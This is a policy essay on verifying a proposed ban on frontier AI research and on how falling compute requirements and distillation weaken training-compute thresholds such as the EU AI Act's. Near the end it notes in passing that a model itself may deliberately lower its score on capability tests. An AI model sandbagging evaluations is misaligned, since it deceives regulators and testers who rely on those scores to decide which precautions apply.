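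Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24. That is enough for most of the small experiments in Barnett's catalogue, so the draft also restricts four kinds of research directly:

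- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for getting around the compute limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. A technical body set up by the treaty could also exempt safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology from the training limits.

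The technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Governments would have to stop banned work and could not fund, teach or publish it.

### Where to draw the line

The draft leaves the exact boundary to the technical body, and much depends on how it reads the words "significantly" and "dramatically". Muon, which reportedly halves training compute, might or might not qualify. Modest gains could also add up to a large one, since ten methods that each made training 35% more efficient would together give a twentyfold gain if their effects multiplied fully.

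The exemption for research on specific applications is no easier to apply. "Attention Is All You Need" tested the Transformer mainly on translation, so an official in 2017 could reasonably have classed it as research on a specific application. Similarly, a hospital group that improves an optimiser for training models to read scans may find that the improvement works just as well for language models.

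Officials could ban broad categories of research, such as all new optimisers, but this would stop a great deal of harmless work. If they instead waited until someone had measured a large gain, many people might already know the method. Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions to be somewhat broad within AI and hope they will do negligible damage outside it.

### How governments would check compliance

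Under the draft, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the boundary and punishes violations. The agency would run a secure channel for people who accidentally discover something restricted. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and station auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum.

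A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours after the inspection was called. But the treaty's governing council would first have to agree unanimously, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore block inspections on its own territory, and most frontier AI development takes place in those two countries.

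Scher and colleagues think monitoring researchers is feasible because few people can do frontier work. The reports and announcements for six leading models credit 2,708 contributors. Allowing for companies that don't publish contributor lists, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A register of 5,000 would cover most people who can train a frontier model, but not everyone who can invent something useful for one. For example, the contestant who described the recent nanoGPT speed records doesn't work in AI.

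### What makes research easier or harder to verify

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a workshop paper describing early work, examines this problem in more detail but takes no position on which research to ban. It considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and academics or others with few resources.

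The need for compute helps inspectors detect only some research. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world, and such clusters were enough to develop around half of the innovations that Barnett studied. Researchers who want to confirm that a method works in large models need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. It is still unclear how much frontier research depends on such tests.

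The small number of experts also makes research easier to restrict, but AI systems may soon do much of the work. They are easy to copy and harder to find than people, but monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

A ban might work mainly by deterring people. Most researchers and companies obey the law, and investors would avoid an illegal field. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people expect the authorities to enforce the ban.

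### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher sorts 28 possible mechanisms into four groups by what they target. Five of the mechanisms, including all three in the last group, aren't verification in the usual sense but would still give other countries more confidence.

| Target | Number | Examples | What they can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Whether a project exists and who is involved |
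| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, research records | What a known laboratory is working on |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of AI models' work | Which methods a run uses, and whether AI models are doing banned research |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Security for algorithms, data and models that can do AI research | Nothing directly, but fewer people could do the research |

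Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective tools against secret projects. Governments already know how to use both. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

He favours automated review for known laboratories. An AI system would read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents and tell inspectors only about suspected violations, so the company could keep the rest private. Another system would check whether anyone was using AI models to do banned research. Inspectors would still need proof that all the relevant work had gone through the review and that the reviewing system could recognise a violation.

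Scher also singles out reviewing training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. If a small team works out a better optimiser on paper, tests it on a few chips and then uses it in a large run, inspectors who missed the first two steps could still find the unfamiliar optimiser in the large run's code. Such a review can therefore detect the results of theoretical research and small experiments when they are used in a monitored run, but it can't reveal what happens on unmonitored chips. Improvements in data are harder to review, because inspectors would need a definition of a prohibited improvement and because current techniques for verifying which data went into a model aren't ready for this.

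Testing finished models could give another warning. If a model is more capable than the permitted compute and methods would explain, someone may have made a prohibited advance. But nobody can predict a model's abilities accurately enough to treat such a result as proof, so it could only justify further investigation.

Scher considers secret data centres the biggest unsolved problem. Investigators can look for both people and chips as long as research needs human experts, but only for chips if AI systems take over all the work. He is still uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

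### Nuclear secrets

The closest precedent in American law is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about producing atomic weapons and the materials for them secret unless officials chose to release it, even if the information came from people outside government. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

The secrecy didn't prevent other countries from building bombs. Soviet spies had obtained details of the American design, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. By 1968 five countries had tested hydrogen bombs. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author had pieced the article together largely from public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily banned publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher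 court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

Secrecy probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but other barriers contributed. Someone with a complete bomb design also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, conspicuous facilities to produce, whereas a better optimiser can be tested on rented chips within hours. The American government also controlled most nuclear research from the start, but companies, universities and hobbyists around the world already know how to train AI models.

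### Encryption

Encryption is closer to machine learning, because the danger comes from an idea that anyone can write as a program. The United States treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes from the 1950s until 1996. Companies could freely sell strong encryption at home but generally had to weaken the versions they sold abroad.

Even complete secrecy did not contain the main ideas. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it classified until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently published the idea in 1976, and a practical method, RSA, soon followed. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that quickly spread abroad. Others printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts.

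The US government lifted most restrictions on commercial and open-source encryption in 2000, after years of pressure from companies, privacy groups and academics. Some of the damage outlasted the restrictions, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit the old weakened encryption, which many websites still supported.

Some training methods, like encryption programs, are fully useful on an ordinary computer as soon as someone copies them. Others bring their largest gains only in very large training runs, so a government that can't stop them from spreading may still be able to control the computing clusters where they matter most. For those methods, AI has a physical bottleneck of the kind that helped governments control nuclear weapons and that encryption lacked.

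### Biological research

In 1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The next year, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules that depended on the danger of each experiment and ruled out a few.

Most researchers cooperated, but the Soviet Union was secretly building up a biological weapons programme. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and Russia acknowledged it only in 1992. Even a project of that size can remain secret for years if nobody has the right to inspect it.

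Scientists paused research again in 2012, after two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. They had planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year. An American advisory board first asked journals to omit details of the experiments, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding certain experiments of this kind, but the pause did not apply to laboratories with other funding.

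Biologists could agree on limits at Asilomar partly because they could name the dangerous organisms and feared an accident in their own laboratories. Machine learning has no comparable list of dangerous methods. The same optimiser can train a model that reads medical scans and one that designs cyberattacks, and researchers disagree about whether more capable AI is dangerous at all. AI companies also have far more money at stake than those biologists did.

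### Free speech and published research in the United States

A ban on publishing AI research would face strong constitutional objections in the United States. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The order against *The Progressive* was a rare exception. A treaty wouldn't remove these objections, since the Supreme Court has held that treaties can't override constitutional rights.

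Courts have extended some of this protection to computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s, but the State Department told him he would need an arms-export licence. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, without deciding whether the export rules violated the amendment. The Supreme Court has never settled whether code is protected.

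The government can regulate conduct more freely than speech. It can refuse to fund certain research, and it can enforce secrecy agreements that its employees signed. A rule about what someone may run on a large cluster would probably be easier to defend than one about what they may write. Courts have not clearly decided whether the right to publish research includes a right to conduct it.

Scher and colleagues suggest that existing export law could help enforce a research ban. American rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", which can require a licence. But the general export rules exempt most information that is public or that researchers have submitted for publication. They also exempt fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. If the government put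 training methods on the control list, a company might need a licence to explain a secret method to one foreign employee, but could post the method online without one. These rules are therefore better suited to keeping secrets inside companies than to stopping public research.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop an inventor who has applied for a patent from disclosing or even using the invention, and officials have used it hundreds of times on cryptography. But the Act would not normally apply to researchers who publish a training method without seeking a patent.

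### How findings spread without permission

Methods spread most simply through publication, as the Transformer and Muon did. Researchers also carry knowledge between employers, and California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor.

A rival can sometimes rebuild a secret method just from knowing that it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's model and, speculatively, 4×10^25 for o1. A ban on publishing methods wouldn't stop this kind of copying if companies could still release products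 that show what is possible.

Distillation transfers a model's abilities without revealing the methods used to build it. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output are enough to distil it into other models. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 8×10^20 FLOP, far below the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. A distilled model of this size is weaker than R1, scoring 62.1% on a difficult science test compared with R1's 71.5%.

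Laboratories already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, and this probably delays their rivals. By one estimate, company-specific know-how accounts for 14–18% of the differences in performance between language models, much less than compute does. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Even a company that learned a rival's method immediately might need three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile. Researchers also move from small companies to large ones, so the leaders gain from copying too.

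Scher thinks that if leading laboratories kept their methods secure, outsiders would have to rely on what the open community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. That would delay a secret project at first, but the project might still be making progress on its own.

### Does a firm cap make a research ban unnecessary?

The case for a research ban also depends on whether new methods bring the same gains in small training runs as in large ones. Based on evidence that many gains grow with compute, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a ban is less necessary than people thought if governments firmly cap the size of training runs, and less effective if training runs keep growing.

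How long a cap on training compute would remain effective depends partly on how fast efficiency improves. Forethought estimates from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency doubled about every 7 months if the growth of training runs is included, but only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At the faster rate, efficiency would rise 380-fold in five years, so a model that takes 3.8×10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. At the slower rate, the gain would be about 25-fold, and the largest model that could fit would be one that takes 2.5×10^25 FLOP today. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the move to the Transformer, so without another invention like it, the cap would last much longer.

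The best reply is that the ban is meant to stop that kind of invention. A low average rate of progress is not very reassuring if a single discovery can use up years of a cap's margin without warning. A cap would also give researchers a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. Forethought's estimate covers only the initial phase of training. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has cleanly measured how gains from reinforcement learning change with scale, and that past progress may be a poor guide to the future.

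A participant in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed, as a compromise, heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting research continue, and guessed that this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. If that is roughly right, a compute cap combined with a review of the methods in large runs would achieve much of what a research ban is meant to achieve, while interfering far less with what people may study or publish.

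### Research limits when compute keeps growing

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, the plan amounts to about a decade of slower, transparent development (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). According to Forethought, governments would try to slow improvements in algorithms while the largest training runs grew from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035.

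The plan favours growth in compute because governments can count chips, whereas a published algorithm can reach a secret project and nobody can take it back. Companies would have to publish their research, which would remove much of the reward for finding a better method first, since rivals could use it immediately. The United States and China could also agree to ban a line of research they considered dangerous.

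Forethought doubts that governments could hold back algorithmic progress while compute grows this much. Suppose an unnoticed method is twice as efficient as current ones at 10^26 FLOP, and its advantage grows as compute to the power 0.35. At 10^32 FLOP it would be about 250 times as efficient. Researchers might attribute a twofold gain to better tuning, but they could hardly miss a 250-fold gain, even if the method were badly implemented. Larger runs may also make new kinds of improvement possible.

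But a method like this is also easier to control. If the same trend held for smaller runs, the method would be much less efficient than current ones at 10^22 FLOP, so a small secret group would have no use for it. It would be valuable only on enormous clusters, where inspectors could read the training code. The plan relies on this difference when it recommends steering companies towards advances that don't spread easily, including algorithms that need a lot of compute. Governments could allow the discovery but would have to refrain from using it, which could be difficult once each knew what the other could gain.

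### Harm to science and abuse of power

A research ban would also affect people who never meant to break it. Researchers who could go to prison for crossing an unclear line would probably avoid legal work near it, and universities might drop whole subjects. Under the encryption rules, Peter Junger, the law professor in *Junger v. Daley*, could not teach some technical material to foreign students without risking a violation. In an emergency, the draft treaty would let the head of the technical body immediately change which research is restricted, for up to 30 days. A legal experiment could then become a crime partway through, although American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair warning.

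In the discussion of the scenario, a critic of AI Futures Project called for criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods and for giving access only to researchers with security clearance. One of the plan's authors replied that such secrecy would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and companies' claims about safety. The author was open to stricter limits if there were the political will and a way to reduce these drawbacks.

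Enforcing a ban would require powers to search researchers' computers, monitor their work and track their jobs, and officials could also use those powers against political opponents. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programmes among the least risky.

Scher and colleagues argue that doing nothing is more dangerous than restricting research, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between two countries as safeguards. This argument will convince only people who already think superintelligence is likely soon. Shared control would also do more to protect the two governments from each other than to protect researchers from either one.

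Another participant in the discussion raised a problem with keeping research secret while American and Chinese officials monitor each other's laboratories. If someone discovered a way to build superintelligence on very few chips, both governments would know about it. Each could then use it secretly, and neither could be sure the other had not.

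## What falling requirements mean for enforcement

Critics of fixed compute thresholds rely on three premises:

1. Developers need less compute each year to train a model with a given ability.
2. Regulators can't reach most of the discoveries that cause this.
3. The gains also work for developers below the threshold.

Some argue that, as requirements fall, a fixed threshold will eventually stop covering the ability that lawmakers had in mind when they set it. The premises are largely true, but this could take one year or nearly twenty. The loss of coverage also matters less if lawmakers mainly wanted to cover whichever models are most capable at the time.

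### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of r every year. The time until it reaches 10^25 FLOP is

t = ln 10 / ln r

Estimates of r differ widely. The 2026 experiment on small models found that better data and recipes together cut requirements by 1.57× a year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated 3×, and the Epoch AI essay's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10×.

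Cost falls faster than the number of operations because chips improve too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) combine the two trends in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The last column of the table includes this improvement.

| Yearly fall in compute requirement | Time to need 10^25 FLOP | Time to need 10^24 FLOP | Time until training costs a tenth as much |
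|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 5.1 years | 10.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2 years | 0.9 years |

One real case roughly fits the middle row. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP then would take about 4×10^24 in October 2026 at the slowest of these rates and 9×10^23 at the middle one. At the fastest it would take 7×10^22, which is below the EU's 10^23 line for a general-purpose model. But if Whitfill's ninefold correction to the 2024 estimate were right, efficiency would improve by only 13% a year, and a tenfold fall in requirements would take about 19 years. Lawmakers can't tell from this evidence whether a threshold needs revising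 every year or hardly ever.

### What each tenfold fall opens up

The next table converts the totals into chips and money, using the same illustrative chip as before (4×10^14 FLOP/s) and a price of $2 per chip-hour. The speed is realistic, because at that speed Epoch AI's estimate of 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 equals 2.78 million chip-hours, close to the 2.788 million that Sanderson and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, the model that R1 builds on.

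| Training compute | Chips for a three-month run | Time on 1,000 chips | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 7.9 years | $139 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 9.5 months | $14 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 1 month | $1.4 million |

A run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost almost all of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. The company could have paid for ten runs of 10^25 FLOP instead. A start-up or a well-funded university group could rent the chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

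The final training run is only part of the cost, however. If that run uses 12% of a company's research compute, as at Z.ai, the company needs about $12 million of compute in total for a 10^24 FLOP model and over $1 billion for a 10^26 FLOP model. A company that copies published methods can skip many experiments, so it would spend less.

Nobody has counted how many organisations could afford each kind of run, but the number of models gives a rough idea. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 15 times as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 (with a range of 45 to 148). The ratio may therefore fall to about two, because far more developers will be able to pass both thresholds. The forecast doesn't cover models below 10^25 FLOP, though many models with today's frontier abilities may eventually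 be in that range.

### Discoveries that reach smaller developers

Regulators miss most of the discoveries that lower compute requirements. A derivation leaves almost no trace, and researchers could have developed about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue on eight H100s. Even under a research ban, inspectors would struggle to find clusters that small. Missing a discovery hardly matters while using it takes 32,000 chips, but it does matter once 320 are enough.

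Whether an algorithmic gain helps smaller developers depends on how it changes with scale. Suppose a new method cuts compute by a factor of 2 for a project that would have taken 10^22 FLOP with the old method, and that factor grows as the old method's compute to the power 0.35. For an ability that used to take 10^26 FLOP, the factor is about 50, so a company now needs only 2×10^24 FLOP. A group with eight chips still can't reach that ability, but a company with several hundred chips can. Regulators who relied on small experiments would have expected the requirement to fall only to 5×10^25 FLOP.

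The requirement then stays at 2×10^24 FLOP until someone finds another improvement. A threshold might therefore work well for years and then, within months of the next improvement, miss most of the abilities it used to cover.

Other gains may shrink in large runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study that Forethought cites, claims that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, the large gains from better data at 10^19 FLOP overstate how fast requirements fall near the legal thresholds. Large developers may also keep their methods secret, which slows the spread of a gain without stopping it. The third premise is therefore most likely to hold for companies one or two steps below a threshold, which are also the most likely to use a gain to reach an ability that the threshold used to cover.

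### Old abilities spread while new ones appear

Pilz and his co-authors separate two effects of rising efficiency. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford to train a model with an existing ability. The *performance effect* is that every developer can train a better model for the same money, including those with the most to spend.

For example, suppose three developers use 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP to train their best models every year, and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. The second developer can reach an ability that only the largest has today in 2.1 years, and the third can reach it in 4.2. But by the time the second developer catches up, the largest can train a model that would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. If the largest developer's training compute also grew fourfold a year, roughly the trend since 2010, that figure would be nearly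 2×10^28.

As training requirements fall, a fixed compute threshold stops covering old abilities but still covers the models in which new ones are likely to appear first. Whether that is good enough depends on the law's purpose. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) point out that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. They read this as a standard that moves with those models, in which case the EU should raise its threshold as the largest models grow. Abilities that have become common would then fall outside the rules by design. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues aims to prevent a particular ability from ever existing, so its cap would fail if requirements fell far enough for developers to reach that ability without exceeding it.

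The largest developers' lead may also shrink. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes research in which each extra dollar of compute improves a model less than the last, so that "meek" models trained with modest resources approach the best ones. Pilz and colleagues allow that something similar could happen in tasks that have a performance ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so further investment could add very little. But in tasks where people compete directly, such as financial trading, even a small lead can remain valuable.

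So far, small developers show little sign of catching up in general. Epoch AI finds that the capability gap between open models and the frontier has stayed roughly constant, although the gap in training compute has grown.

Some dangerous abilities have always taken too little compute to reach a general threshold. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Efficiency gains make little difference to that problem, because such tools were already far below every threshold.

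### How much warning a regulator gets

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users. Governments can use this time to prepare, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or by paying leading developers to build defences against cyberattacks.

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and waits for requirements to fall before training its own model, the leader's advantage lasts 2.1 years if requirements fall 3× a year, or one year if they fall 10×. But the real gap can be much shorter, as with the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 within months. DeepSeek published the weights of one of them, R1, so a malicious user could download it without paying to train a model.

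The useful deadline is therefore the first release of an open-weight model with the dangerous ability. Epoch AI describes the lag of open models as roughly constant but doesn't give it in months, and the case of reasoning suggests planning for months rather than years. A new ability that depends on a much larger training run could take longer to copy. The warning period can also start late, because developers may not notice everything a new model can do. If open models are nine months behind and testers take three months to find a dangerous ability, governments have six months left.

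A compute threshold helps with this even if it does nothing to slow the spread. Providers in the EU have to notify the Commission of a model that meets the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission should know which models to examine near the start of the critical period. This only works if someone tests those models thoroughly and tells the people who would have to build the defences.

### Distillation

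Distillation is the hardest case for a threshold, because a developer can get the results of a huge training run without carrying one out. The developer trains a student model on the answers of a stronger teacher model. In one early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

How much of its teacher's ability a student model acquires depends on the subject and the student's size. The table gives the scores of R1 and some of its distilled versions on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA), as listed by Epoch AI.

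| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half on the other tests. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. It also warns that students can do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that a company usually still needs its own reinforcement learning to build a strong reasoning model.

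These limits do little to protect a compute threshold. A several-fold reduction in compute is enough to take a model from 3×10^25 FLOP to below 10^25. A malicious user may need only one narrow ability, and the reduction for that ability can be much larger.

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what developers need to distil R1. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on that much text takes about 2×10^22 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the EU's threshold. This is one company's accusation against its competitors, and the amount of text doesn't show how much the models improved. But the case suggests that the best place to detect distillation is the teacher's customer records. The provider can see an account requesting unusually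 many answers, whereas an inspector at the student's data centre would see an ordinary, fairly small training job.

### How EU law counts a student's compute

The European Commission (2025) defines training compute in two ways in its guidelines. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model presents systemic risk, it counts cumulative compute, which includes compute used to generate synthetic data under recital 111 of the act. The compute a teacher model uses to answer questions therefore counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not towards the 10^23 one.

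Counting those answers makes little difference, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. Suppose a teacher took 5×10^25 FLOP to train and has 200 billion active parameters. Writing 100 billion tokens takes about 4×10^22 FLOP. If the student's own training takes 3×10^24, its total under each method of counting is:

| What the regulator counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's training | 3.00×10^24 FLOP |
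| The student's training and the teacher's answers | 3.04×10^24 FLOP |
| The student's training, the teacher's answers and the teacher's training | 5.30×10^25 FLOP |

Only the last method takes the student above 10^25 FLOP. According to Technology's Legal Edge's reading of the guidelines, the compute used for a general-purpose model also counts toward a distilled version of it, and the same reasoning could apply to systemic risk. It is less clear whether that reasoning would apply to a company that trains on answers from a competitor's model, since the company may not know how much compute the teacher took. The Commission might know from the notification for the teacher, but would first have to establish which teacher the company used.

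Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that distilling a capable student model with less than 10^25 FLOP may not keep it outside the EU act's rules, because the EU can also classify a model by its results on benchmarks and other technical tests. California's and New York's definitions of a frontier model depend on the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so a student below it falls outside them unless its own later training takes it above that threshold.

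### Thresholds as a first filter

Hooker (2024) makes the broadest case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number. She writes that the EU had not justified its choice of 10^25, nor the United States its choice of 10^26, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also shows that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

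Comparing the parameter counts of an older model and a newer one doesn't show how their training compute differs, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. A small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute as a large one trained on little. The comparison shows that methods improved, but not that compute has stopped mattering. Among models trained with similar methods, more compute still generally gives a better model.

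Her objection about improvements made after the main training run is stronger. A developer can improve a model by letting it reason for longer or by choosing the best of several answers, and neither adds to training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that various later improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. A model can therefore become considerably more dangerous while its FLOP count barely changes.

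Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but say Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They would use a threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve testing, then use the test results to decide which precautions a developer has to take. Compute suits a filter that has to work early and with little effort, because developers can estimate it before training and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the code. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes thresholds as a way to select potentially dangerous models for closer attention.

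Using a compute threshold as a filter for testing addresses the complaint that many models above it are harmless, since those models can pass the tests and avoid further restrictions. It doesn't help much when falling requirements allow dangerous models to be trained below the threshold, because those models are never sent for testing. Heim and Koessler suggest that compute may become a less reliable indicator of risk gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. That is plausible if progress comes from a steady series of small gains, but less so if it comes from another invention like the Transformer.

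Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also objects that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute. The effect is probably small for most of them, because compute is already expensive. It could matter just above a threshold, where a slightly smaller run would free a company from years of testing and reporting.

### Comparing the remedies

Governments could respond to falling requirements in several ways, each of which needs different information and affects different people.

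| Remedy | What the regulator must observe | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Smaller and smaller training runs | A growing number of small developers |
| Update it by delegated act | How fast requirements fall and how many models pass the line | The Commission, then any developer the new figure covers |
| Add capability tests | Finished models | Developers and testers |
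| Regulate by size or spending | Company accounts | Large companies, even if their models are harmless |
| Cap total research compute | All the chips or chip-hours that a company uses | Leading laboratories and other heavy users of chips |

*Lowering the threshold* keeps it tied to the same ability, but only for a while. If the EU had to lower its threshold by a factor of 3 every year, it would reach 4×10^22 FLOP after five years, which eight H100s can perform in about five months. At a factor of 10, it would reach 10^20 FLOP, which takes the same machine nine hours. The regulator would then have to supervise universities and hobbyists. Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold needn't fall this fast, because society may adapt to an ability or find defences against it. They also point out that the gains that justify lowering the threshold bring more small developers above the existing one,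 and that sparing those developers would mean raising it.

The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, without a new law. Article 51 directs it to consider algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think the second phrase may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more companies train a model with 10^25 FLOP but don't make that model any more capable. Heim and Koessler also recommend reviewing a threshold at least every couple of months, which is much more often than any legislature would.

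The Commission could also have the threshold move automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, whereas fixed thresholds would cover more every year. A steady number would suit a small regulator. But if the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP rises to 6.4×10^26 in three years. At the 3× rate, the compute needed for an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP falls to about 4×10^23 in the same period, so the gap between the two would widen faster than under a fixed threshold.

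Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. With a percentile, a developer can't know where the line will be until the other models have come out. Basing the threshold on the previous year's models would solve this.

*Capability tests* address the problem most directly, because they measure what a model can do regardless of how its developer trained it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, order its provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

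The tests are less developed than the powers. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result, failing to find an ability doesn't prove that a model lacks it, and a company, or even the model itself, may deliberately lower the score. The Commission's guidelines acknowledge that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. Testing also comes too late to prevent the training run, and it can't help with a model nobody has thought to test.

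The regulator therefore needs a second filter for models below the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users. The AI Act already presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. With user numbers, the regulator could identify a popular distilled model, but only after release, and would miss one that a small group uses in private. It would also help to run cheap standard tests on every notable open-weight release, since the regulator can download those models without the developer's help.

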